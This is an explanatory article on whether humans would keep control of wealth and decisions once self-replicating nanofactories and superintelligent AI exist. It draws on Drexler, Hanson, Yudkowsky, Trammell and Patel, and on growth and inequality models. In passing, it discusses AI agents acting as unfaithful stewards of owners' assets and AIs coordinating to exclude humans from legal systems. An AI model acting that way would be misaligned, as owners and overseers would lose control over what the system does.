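# Would humans keep control of a world of self-replicating nanotechnology and superintelligence?

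## The scenario and what "control" means

Self-replicating nanotechnology is a hypothetical technology in which molecular-scale machines would build products, and more machines like themselves, out of cheap raw materials. Superintelligence, also hypothetical, is AI that would far exceed people at nearly all mental work. Since the 1980s, writers on the future have asked whether the machines' legal owners, or any other humans, would still decide what happens in a world that had both.

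A replicator is a machine that can build a working copy of itself, either alone or as part of a factory system. Molecular manufacturing means building products by positioning reactive molecules under program control so that each bonds at a chosen place. The idea owes most to the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2006) called the machines that would position the molecules "assemblers" and expected them to run on fuel or sunlight and make almost anything, including more assemblers, from common materials. But he told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, that atomically precise manufacturing (a later name for much the same technology) does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. His design work calls for placing molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres,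 roughly the width of a small atom.

Drexler also gave up his early picture of tiny free-standing replicators. In a letter he added to the 2006 edition, he called that approach needlessly complex and inefficient and proposed the nanofactory instead, a machine of desktop size or larger that makes large products from simple chemicals. He had made the same point in a 2004 journal paper. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on that paper, he still held that runaway replicators are physically possible, but said that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need them.

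This revision matters less for the question of control than it may seem. Drexler estimated that a 10-kilogram nanofactory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. If one of those products can be a second nanofactory, the factory is a replicator, and the stock of factories has a short doubling time (the time a stock of machines, or an economy, takes to double). The revision does change how the copying starts, since an owner now orders it, whereas a stray speck of dust might have started it without any order in the earlier picture.

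Superintelligence can mean a single AI system or a collection of them, so long as it far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Cheap computers make a collection more likely. Drexler imagined that a 10-kilogram run could produce a stack of laptops with a billion processors each. An agent is a system that chooses its own actions toward some aim, and in this scenario most agents are self-copying AI systems that do the world's work. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, the number of agents would grow with the number of computers and could plausibly reach trillions.

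The combination matters because production still needs human hands and human judgement. Replicators would remove the need for the first, and superintelligence the need for the second. Neither alone would be enough to remove people from production, a conclusion that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reached from opposing positions in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that a factory could run without the rest of the economy. Besides control of atoms, it would need quality control, waste management and error recovery with no person involved, and he thought this required artificial intelligence far more advanced than anything then available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, found such a factory more plausible, but he thought that design and debugging would stay hard after manufacturing had become easy. He noted that people control every bit inside a computer,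 yet it still takes an international supply chain of millions of programmers to make the bits do what anyone wants.

Yudkowsky added that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine may make 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside. While it does, the people who make the chip or find the bugs have leverage over the whole system, regardless of who legally owns it. A superintelligence that could do their work would end that leverage.

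### What exists in late 2026

The AI half of the scenario is much nearer than the nanotechnology half. AI agents that work for hours on their own already exist, and firms use them mainly to write software, though people still set their goals and check much of their work. Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley dismissed the idea in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. Three years later a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed it and asked for experiments. Drexler reports the committee's conclusion that the technology's likely performance "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". He counts the report as a vindication, but the quoted words are more guarded than that. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 overview from Biostasis, describes some experiments done since then with an inverted form of the scanning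 tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms. The researchers used molecules bound to a surface as tools to remove selected hydrogen and silicon atoms, place carbon fragments at chosen sites, and join carbon to carbon by repeated mechanical operations. These experiments have produced a small but growing set of reproducible reactions. Biostasis says this is not a molecular assembler, and nothing in it copies itself.

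### How the question arose

In 1986 Drexler began with the question of survival. He wrote that replicators could outcompete living things and that advanced AI systems could accumulate enough knowledge and power to displace people, so people would need to find ways to make thinking machines "law-abiding citizens". But he also warned readers not to let this new danger hide an older one, states using both technologies as instruments of power, which might lead them to simply discard their people.

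In their debate on a blog in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about speed. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else and became a singleton, a single decision-making body able to settle any major dispute in the world. Hanson expected slower growth, spread over many parties that depended on trade with one another. He also expected the great disruption to come from emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular people's brains that behave as those people would.

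Property came up only in passing, but the remarks on it anticipate much of the later argument. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, wrote that biological humans could keep their wealth as owners of capital only if the ems were obedient and controllable enough. He added that the same obedience would make it feasible for somebody to use the ems to set up a singleton, so one owner might end up with everything. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems, even if no single AI had gained a large lead. Hanson thought that some limited form of human property would survive.

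In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless strong redistribution or a shock such as a large war interrupts it. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour have complemented each other. When there are too few workers to use all the hammers, hammers lose value and labour gains it, so workers also benefit as the rich accumulate capital. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit on inequality.

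In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) replies to the essay and picks out two of its claims. The first is that labour's share of income goes to zero, so the capital share (the part of all income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers) goes to one hundred percent. The second is that once this happens, a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht also complains of losing track of the argument's parts, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. In a 2026 interview, Patel returned to wages, taxes and the capital share with Trammell and with Alex Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. They also discussed the possibility that some humans or AIs might value accumulating wealth for its own sake. Over the same two years,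 legal scholars worked on the related question of whether AI systems would have reason to honour human property and contracts.

### Title, control, influence and welfare

These writers disagree partly about what machines will do and partly about what counts as losing control. Four terms help separate the two questions.

Title is the legal right to an asset. A nominal owner is the person or body that holds title, whether or not they direct what the asset does. Control is the power to decide what an asset or institution does and to enforce that decision. Influence is broader and comes in degrees. It is how much outcomes would differ if a person's wishes were different and everything else stayed the same. Welfare is how well a person's life goes.

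A person can have some of the four without the others, though in ordinary life they often go together. For example, when a six-year-old girl inherits a large company, a trustee votes the shares, hires the managers and decides what she may spend until she grows up. (In a common-law trust, the trustee also holds the legal title, and the girl has a right to the benefit. If a guardian manages property that stays in her name, she has the title too.) She controls nothing, but her welfare may be excellent, and she has some influence, since a decent trustee will pay for piano lessons if she wants them. Her welfare and influence depend on whether the trustee is a faithful agent, one who does what the owner would want even when the owner cannot check. She has two safeguards, since a court can remove a bad trustee and in twelve years she will be able to read the accounts herself. Humans who owned firms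 run by superintelligent agents might have neither safeguard, because they would not grow up into the agents' equals and the court might rely on similar agents.

Someone who holds a hundred of a company's billion shares legally owns them, collects the dividends and can sell at any time, but one ten-millionth of the vote gives them no control over the company and almost no influence. All the shareholders together can still dismiss the board. A group can therefore have control that none of its members has, provided they can act together.

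Another example is the constitutional monarch, who signs every law but leaves the decisions to ministers governing in the monarch's name. The monarch lives well and may occasionally influence a decision by speaking privately with the prime minister. The formal powers survive largely because the monarch does not use them. A monarch who started refusing to sign laws would probably soon lose the power to refuse. Human owners in the scenario could end up with similar titles, which everyone respects as long as the owners don't exercise them.

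Even monarchs who did rule had limited control. Drexler noted that kings had to act within the traditions of monarchy and the practicalities of power to stay kings, and that people in modern democracies affect what the state does, though no one can claim to control it. Since nobody has complete control now, it is a poor standard for judging the future. A fairer test is whether people would have about as much influence as they have today over their own lives and over large decisions.

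Loss can also be absolute, leaving a person poorer or less safe than before, or relative, leaving the person with a smaller share of a larger total. Suppose a family owns 1 percent of an economy. If the economy grows a millionfold and the family's share falls a thousandfold, the family becomes a thousand times richer but owns only a hundred-thousandth of the total. Hanson expected something like this for people who live on into an age of ems and AIs without producing anything. He thought they would keep a tiny fraction of future income, which would be plenty for survival amid such vast wealth.

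Whether that is a good outcome depends on what people want the wealth for. It would buy food, medicine and comfort many times over, but little of what depends on having a large share relative to others, such as voting power, a winning bid for scarce land, or a say in what happens to the rest of the solar system.

How one person fares is also a separate question from whether humanity keeps control. In Patel's summary of his essay with Trammell, full automation will probably leave the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors in control of all the galaxies. Humans as a group would still control everything in that future, but nearly every individual would have lost out. Conversely, a pensioner might live safely, comfortably and without complaint in a world where AI agents make every significant decision and humans as a group have no power.

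### Four ways to lose

People could lose wealth or influence in four main ways. Through dilution, an owner's share falls because other holdings grow faster, even though nobody takes anything. With unfaithful agents, the owner keeps legal title, but the agents use the assets for ends the owner would not choose. Under expropriation, property is taken without the owner's consent, by force or by a change in the law. Through political exclusion, people lose their influence over the state once it no longer needs their work, taxes or military service.

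Preventing one of these losses may do nothing to prevent the others. Perfectly faithful agents would not slow dilution, and they could make political exclusion easier, since a ruler's agents would be faithful too. One loss can also lead to another. Owners whose share has shrunk to almost nothing have fewer resources to resist expropriation, and people without influence over the state have no obvious way to reverse a change in the law.

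## How fast self-copying production grows, and who gets ahead

A stock of self-copying machines grows like money at compound interest, because the new machines help to build the next ones. If N₀ machines exist at the start and the stock doubles every T days, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Forty doublings turn one machine into about 1.1 trillion. This takes forty days if the number doubles every day, a little over three years if it doubles every month, and forty years if it doubles every year. Starting with more machines helps much less than copying them faster, because an owner who begins with a thousand machines instead of one saves only about ten doublings.

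The formula holds only while every machine keeps copying and nothing runs short. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect that a real replicator would wear out after some number of copies, or that its owner would switch it to other work once there were enough replicators. Either would lengthen the doubling time, while shortages can end exponential growth altogether.

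### Energy, heat and materials

Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, or 2 × 10^13 watts. About 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, the figure Freitas uses in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). The Earth reflects roughly 30 percent of this and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10^17 watts, which is 6,000 times what people use. If the economy kept doubling from its present size without becoming more energy-efficient, it would use more energy than the Earth absorbs by the thirteenth doubling, when its energy use would be 8,192 times today's.

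Nuclear power would not raise this ceiling much, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out that the planet would become uninhabitable if it produced far more energy than it receives from the Sun. Moving into space would help, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. Capturing all of that output would allow about thirty further doublings.

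A small stock of machines can double many more times than a whole economy can. Suppose one machine draws a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater, and the number of machines doubles daily. After twenty days there are a million machines, which together need the output of one large power station. Two weeks later they use as much energy as all of humanity, and less than two weeks after that they use as much as the Earth absorbs. For most of this time, energy statistics would show nothing unusual.

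Freitas studied a more extreme case, in which runaway replicators turn all living matter into copies of themselves. He calculated that the descendants of a single replicator that needed 100 seconds per copy could finish in about two hours if nothing slowed them. He also estimated that replicators drifting on the wind would need about a month to spread from one place, but somebody who released them at a million places could cut this to 40 minutes. Scarce elements could also slow copying. Some designs he examined need so much sulphur that copying might take up to 41 times as long, though a designer might avoid some shortages by choosing other materials.

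Waste heat is harder to avoid. In the designs Freitas thought likely, building a kilogram of machine releases about 100 megajoules. Once the replicators give off as much heat as the Earth's surface can shed at a given temperature, their growth is no longer exponential. They can add mass only at a constant rate, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. If the surface warms to 27°C, the replicators reach this point when they weigh 0.001 percent as much as all living things. By his formula, they get there in under two hours, but the last seventeen or so doublings take seven months. Replicators that kept the extra warming to about 4°C would need about 20 months for the whole process, and Freitas thought people watching for them would have time to respond.

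The heat limit depends on engineering that nobody has done. Drexler has argued that nearly reversible chemical steps might cut the waste heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousand times less, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. An owner running nanofactories on purpose would still have to get rid of the heat, but would escape some of Freitas's other limits, since trucks can deliver sulphur and production doesn't have to wait for the wind.

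Design and testing impose a different kind of limit. The formula gives the number of copies of a finished machine, but a trillion factories are of little military or commercial use without designs for things to make in them. Superintelligence would speed up design, but a component that has to survive a year of wear may still need a long test. Yudkowsky's doubts about debugging imply that a group with practically unlimited manufacturing capacity could still spend months finding the faults in a new aircraft.

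### Estimates of the doubling time

No nanofactory exists yet, so its doubling time can only be estimated. Freitas cites Drexler's calculation that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, roughly as fast as the quickest bacteria divide. Estimates for ordinary robots and factories are based on economic data and give much longer doubling times.

Davidson and Hadshar call a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories an "industrial explosion". They expect AI to direct human workers first, then to run factories without them, and eventually to develop nanotechnology. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling might take about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

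Davidson and Hadshar reached this figure in two ways. The buildings and equipment of American manufacturers are worth about twice what the manufacturers add in value each year, so the sector would need about two years to reproduce itself. They shortened this to a year or less because they expect AI to run the factories better. They also considered a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but they lengthened this to about a year because somebody would also have to build the factories. They call the note rough, and it is not quite consistent, since in an appendix they conclude that the first doublings would take "a few years".

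*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar result from much more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from every other in 2017. He assumed that robots and computers replaced all the workers and that the economy reinvested its output in more machinery, materials and energy. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. With 2017 production methods, the economy could double about once a year. If it reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

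This rate applies to an economy that is already automated. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them, so Binder thinks total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, which uses the same tables, identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck. Every industry needs time to produce enough to replace its own equipment and inputs, and the slowest essential industry limits the growth of the whole economy. Binder adds that at today's costs, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

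Small parts can also cause delays. According to *How fast could robot production scale up?*, by the research group Epoch AI, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. But the current supply of reducers, a type of high-precision gear, would limit them to about 500,000 robots a year. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this limit as demand grows, but for now the need for reducers gives outsiders leverage.

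The doubling time could also shrink as the machines improve. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how costs have fallen with experience in many industries. In the economy as a whole, three doublings of production have roughly halved costs, and a machine that costs half as much can copy itself twice as fast. They calculated that the number of humanoid robots could double about thirty times, a billionfold increase, before the robots used 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Costs could fall a lot over that many doublings, and they conclude that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. They checked this against how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

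Thirty doublings is probably too generous for the economy as a whole. Power stations, mines and factories are already common, unlike humanoid robots, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that slower learning in these industries could limit overall growth. Suppose the economy has only twelve doublings left, the first takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three. The doubling time then falls to about three weeks by the end. The twelve doublings take between five and six years, more than half of which goes to the first three. If each halving takes five doublings instead, the final doubling time is about ten weeks. On these assumptions, very fast growth starts late and does not last long, unless nanotechnology arrives early or industry moves into space.

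Many economists would reject even the slower figures. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which explains the method behind Binder's estimate, reports that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at most. Binder replies that economists have mostly avoided asking what happens if AI can do all human work. Their forecasts are better evidence about whether such an economy will arrive soon than about how fast it would grow once it arrived.

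### What a head start is worth

Suppose two groups have the same technology and the same starting stock, but one begins L days before the other. If each group's stock doubles every T days, the leader has 2^(L/T) times as many machines as the follower while both keep growing.

| Head start | Doubling time of one day | Doubling time of one month | Doubling time of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 128 times | 1.2 times | 1.01 times |
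| 30 days | About 1 billion times | 2 times | 1.06 times |
| Six months | More than the Earth could hold | 64 times | 1.4 times |
| Two years | More than the Earth could hold | About 17 million times | 4 times |

A month's lead is therefore overwhelming if production doubles every day, but makes almost no difference if it doubles every year. Competitors in advanced technology are often months or years apart, so the doubling time may determine whether the leader has any serious rivals.

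Even a twofold economic lead might matter in a war. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the idea that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That figure fits how long countries have historically taken to double their output, but it is a rough guide, because a country may have twice as many factories as its rival and still make the same kinds of weapons.

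The ratio also stays constant only if both groups keep the same doubling time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a case where larger economies grow faster because they improve their technology faster. Output then follows Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. If a country starts with twice its rival's output, it will have three times as much as the rival when its own output has doubled, and six times as much when its output has grown fivefold. Real growth would stop following this curve before it reached infinity, but a modest early lead could become very large before then.

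Physical limits, however, let followers catch up. In the earlier example, where a kilowatt machine doubles daily, the leader reaches the Earth's energy limit after about 47 days. A follower who starts 30 days late has only about 131,000 machines at that point, but would catch up a month later if nothing stopped it. So a temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader takes the sunlight, land or minerals that the follower would need, or stops the follower by force. Forethought similarly argues that a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead could stay ahead after losing its technological advantage.

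A large number of machines doesn't automatically give anyone this power. Yudkowsky noted that a group with a week's lead would still need to design weapons, surveillance or some other means of governing people. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson also asked what the first group to achieve self-copying would gain. His scenarios start with placing some atoms precisely. Next come general-purpose factories, small factories in or near homes, and factories so cheap that they usually stand idle. The last is a factory that can copy itself in much less than a year. He thought the more conservative scenarios were more likely.

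The order matters because self-copying gives a larger advantage if production was expensive just before it arrived. It saves little if most households already have a cheap factory that sits idle. But if one group goes straight from today's industry to self-copying factories, its costs fall suddenly while everyone else's stay high. Hanson accepted that this could destabilise commerce or military relations. How suddenly the change came would depend on the copying time, the leader's head start and whether anyone had designs ready to use.

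### Could one group leave the world economy?

Yudkowsky argues that a group with full molecular manufacturing could pull far ahead of everyone else because it would not depend on suppliers. A company that writes better software still buys chips and electricity from other firms, and its own improvements cannot make either cheaper. The group with molecular manufacturing could build its own solar cells and computers from common atoms, so each improvement would help produce the next, and its gains could compound without the rest of the world economy.

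He accepted that nanotechnology might instead develop gradually, with many countries sharing some of their results and nuclear weapons deterring anyone who had only crude replicators. He was more confident that races become less stable as groups bring more of the supply chain in-house. Today, a laboratory result that improves batteries by 50 percent may go unused because nobody can manufacture them cheaply. With nanofactories, a rival might put the new battery into every weapon within minutes. If the researchers are also software running ten thousand times as fast as people, a fifty-minute lead gives them almost a year of extra work.

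Hanson (1999) had already criticised this kind of picture in *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means economic self-sufficiency). He argued that people became rich through a worldwide division of labour, in which specialists trade with each other, and that writers about the future keep imagining something closer to a self-sufficient tribe. When he wrote, manufacturing made up about 15 percent of economic output and manufacturing equipment about 5 percent. Nanotechnology by itself seemed likely to make only the equipment cheap. A group might be able to live entirely on its own production, but Hanson doubted that it would want to, because groups that kept trading would stay more capable.

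He later added an argument about timing in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He accepted that physics permits full nanotechnology but complained that Drexler had given no reason to expect it to arrive suddenly. He guessed that the technology had come perhaps 10 to 30 percent of the way in 27 years, so it might need another one to three centuries. Being able to do things quickly once the technology is complete doesn't mean that anyone will complete it quickly, or long before everyone else.

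Superintelligence weakens both of Hanson's arguments. The estimate of centuries assumes research at the pace of recent decades, and a large population of AI researchers might work much faster. The division of labour also changes. People specialise partly because nobody can learn every trade, so the world's knowledge is spread over millions of people in many firms. A single company could match the world's division of labour by running a million copies of an AI system and training each for a different trade. Hanson gives good reasons to think that advanced production needs many specialised plants, but they don't show that it needs many owners.

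The gains from trade would still be large at first, since other people own most of the world's mines, factories and land. Forethought suggests that a country that suddenly stopped trading might lose two-thirds of its output. Whether it could bear this loss depends on how fast its output doubles. Recovering would take 1.6 doublings, which is about nineteen months if output doubles yearly but only eleven days if it doubles weekly, a delay a leader might well accept.

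This calculation assumes that isolation reduces output once without changing the growth rate. If isolation also slows growth, the loss compounds. If a self-sufficient group's output doubles every 40 days while that of the economies it left doubles every 30, then after 360 days the group has doubled its output nine times and the others twelve times, so it has fallen behind by a factor of eight. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's arguments differ mainly in what they assume about this effect. Hanson's argument depends on trade and shared discoveries continuing to raise growth rates even after AI can do every job. Yudkowsky's runaway leader is possible only if one group has almost everything that matters for growth, including the research.

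In Forethought's calculation, a country's share of world output matters more than how early it starts. If a country with 25 percent of world output cuts itself off, the other countries can trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely cut itself off. The United States has about a quarter now, but Forethought thinks that leading in AI could raise its share above half, much as Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

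The leader might also fail to keep its discoveries to itself, which Forethought finds the most convincing reason to doubt that it would pull away. AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their systems abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. German manufacturers, for instance, might use American AI to build better robots in Germany. Rivals could also take apart machines they had bought, or steal the designs. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so they would not keep up with a country progressing a hundred times faster than normal. That argument is strong if people do the copying, but followers with capable AI of their own could study a captured machine almost as quickly as the leader designed it.

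### How many owners there would be at the start

To start as the only owner, one party would need a factory system that makes nearly all its own parts, AI that can do the research, and a lead several times longer than the doubling time. It would also need to stop everyone else from copying the technology, buying it or intervening by force. These conditions could all be met, particularly if a superintelligence designed a working nanofactory in secret. But if any one failed, there could be several owners or many.

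In Forethought's example of a company trying to outgrow the world, the outcome depends heavily on how fast the company's capital doubles. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. If its capital doubles once a year, it ends with about $1.7 trillion. Forethought considers the company's success plausible but unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to step in.

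If Davidson, Hadshar and Binder are roughly right about the early years, most head starts would put the leader only modestly ahead, and there would be many owners at the start. They would include the governments and firms that control AI, and whoever owned the power stations, mines, land and factories that the first robots needed. Binder expects investors to bid heavily for machinery and construction workers, so some of today's owners could sell at very high prices or keep a stake in what replaced their businesses. People who owned little would have little to sell except their labour, which might be valuable only until there were enough robots to replace it.

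## Whether owners would keep their share of wealth

Shares of wealth could change enormously even if courts kept enforcing property law and every machine obeyed its owner. People who work for a living could see their share of income fall towards zero, and some owners could fall far behind others just by spending more or investing less well.

### Wages against capital

Whether workers gain or lose relative to owners depends on whether capital and labour are complements or substitutes. Two inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes, and substitutes when one can do the other's job. Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Albrecht's example, if wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2.

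In a standard model, σ stays constant and competition pays each input what one more unit of it would add to output. Then

capital income ÷ wages = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker and c is a constant. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so owners who pile up capital end up with a smaller share of income. If σ is above 1, their share grows. Capital now gets roughly a third of all income. Suppose each worker came to have a hundred times as much of it. With σ at 0.5, the capital share would fall to about half a percent, and with σ at 2 it would rise to 83 percent.

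Trammell and Patel illustrate the case of low σ with a desert where a few people own every oasis and sell the water at a high price. An owner who digs another oasis earns more. But if all of them dig until water is plentiful, the price falls faster than the quantity rises, and their combined income drops. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as evidence that capital has behaved like this so far. The review found that capital does not replace labour easily, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the bottleneck. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could each do a worker's job, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better.

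Full automation would push σ far above 1. When robots build, staff and repair the factories, the millionth robot can be about as useful as the thousandth, because a shortage of human workers no longer limits production. A worker can't charge more than it costs to hire a machine for the same job, while income from machines grows with their number. Wages therefore shrink toward zero as a share of total income, and the capital share tends to 1. Trammell and Patel later added a note that people might still work, and might even earn very high wages in absolute terms.

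Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share but doubts that the share would reach 100 percent. That would require either machines that can perfectly replace people in every task or capital that accumulates without limit. Capital keeps accumulating only if the return on one more machine covers its loss of value and rewards investors for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year because it soon becomes obsolete. If investors want another 3 percent for waiting, each new machine would always have to return more than 33 percent a year. If a shortage of land or anything else pushed the return below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with the capital share at 70 or 80 percent.

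A stock of machines that doubles every year earns about 100 percent a year, so the economy in this scenario would easily clear Albrecht's hurdle at first. He is right that it could not do so forever, since energy would run short, but the capital share might be very high by then. Thirteen doublings would take today's economy past the Earth's energy limit. If capital per worker grew by that much and then stopped, the capital share under the formula would be 69 percent with σ at 1.2, and 98 percent with σ at 2. So the share would still rise despite Albrecht's objection, and how far it rises depends on whether people keep wanting something that machines cannot supply.

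In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to go on preferring human art, human company and human lovers however good robots become, and he thinks this preference will create jobs. He points out that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1 percent did two centuries later, while the rest found jobs that nobody could have imagined beforehand.

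Imas has some experimental evidence for such a preference. He told Patel about a study that measured how much real money people would pay for an art print. If only one print existed, they would pay much more for it when a person had made it than when an AI system had. If there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. People seem to be paying for a connection with the artist, which weakens when the artist serves many buyers.

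A preference for human work supports the labour share only if people spend a large part of their money on that work. In the same conversation with Patel, Trammell accepted that the capital share could go either way. If people soon had enough of everything that machines make, the price of those things could fall faster than their quantity rose, leaving most spending for human services. Patel noted that something similar has happened with computing, which takes a falling share of the economy even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold.

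But Trammell thinks machines will more likely keep producing new kinds of goods. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that automation would give people all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted, leaving only singers to spend money on. Instead, people found other things to buy and still spend a negligible share of their money on singers.

Trammell also argues that someone who is content with a good house and plenty of human company will eventually stop accumulating capital, while someone who wants to explore the universe will keep reinvesting. After long enough, the explorer will have most of the wealth, so the capital share of the whole economy will approach the capital share of the explorer's spending, which is about 1. Thompson gives good reasons to think that people could keep earning wages, but not that those wages would keep up with the fortunes of the most determined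 savers.

### Who would own the capital

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth, since about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income coefficient to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

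Poorer people hold a different mix of assets, however. Ownership of shares in public companies has a Gini coefficient well over 0.9. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of these shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans had none. The poorer half keep about half their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel consider a particularly bad investment for an automated world. An ordinary house doesn't help anyone make chips, robots or energy, and people with quadrillions of dollars won't want one. Little of its value comes from the land, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

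If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, each person's share of wealth would stay the same. Scott Alexander considers this possibility in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his scenario, everyone would have equally good AI advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. AI systems would also found the companies, so people without money would lose their usual way of getting rich.

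Money would also buy results more reliably than it does today. Samuel Langley had government funding for his aeroplane, but the Wright brothers, two bicycle-makers spending their own money, beat him. Talented people are hard to identify and sometimes refuse to be hired, but anyone who could pay for the computers could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer. Rich people would then no longer need anything a poor inventor could offer.

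Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that shares of wealth would stay fixed. Some rich people might have thousands of children and divide their fortunes, while others would not. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million after a year, while a friend who spent everything would still have only the $50,000 income. A thousand years later, the largest gap might be between generations, because people who had been saving since the start could be vastly richer than anyone born recently.

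Trammell and Patel expect the gap between the rich and everyone else to widen, because people differ in both their saving rates and their returns. The rich have historically saved more, and a small difference in saving could compound for centuries once scarce labour no longer limited the return on their capital.

Returns differ partly because many fast-growing companies are private. Much of their value lies in knowledge that outsiders find hard to assess, and publishing the details could destroy that value. Only large investors can pay for a proper investigation. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. By June 2026, though, Trammell sounded less worried about this. He told Patel that investing in the whole economy was already fairly easy and that he expected it to become easier. The case for ever-growing inequality therefore depends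 more on saving than on private markets.

Owners' shares of wealth also depend on their attitudes to risk. Suppose an investment either triples in a year or becomes worthless, with even chances. Someone who stakes everything each year gains 50 percent a year on average, but has only one chance in 1,024 of having anything left after ten years. Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash will typically gain about 6 percent a year. The Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, recommends this stake. According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time.

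In Trammell and Patel's account, the people who eventually own nearly everything start out among the richest, save the most, take about the right amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their heirs to carry on. The last condition used to be the hardest to meet. Heirs have often spent family fortunes, but they or their children could go back to work. In an automated economy, a family that spent its capital would have almost no way to earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect families to set up stricter trusts, perhaps using AI agents that can keep to a policy more firmly than people do.

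### Dilution over forty doublings

Suppose the economy doubles 40 times and one owner's wealth doubles 10 percent less often, or 36 times. The owner's wealth grows by a factor of 2^36, or about 70 billion, but the economy grows by a factor of 2^40, so the owner keeps only a sixteenth of the original share. More generally, if the economy doubles n times and an owner's wealth doubles a fraction f less often, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 2^((1−f)n) and the owner keeps 2^(−fn) of the original share.

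| How much less often the owner's wealth doubles | Part of the original share kept | Times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | About three-quarters | About 830 billion |
| 10 percent | One sixteenth | About 70 billion |
| 25 percent | About one thousandth | About 1 billion |
| 50 percent | About one millionth | About 1 million |
| It never doubles | About one trillionth | No richer |

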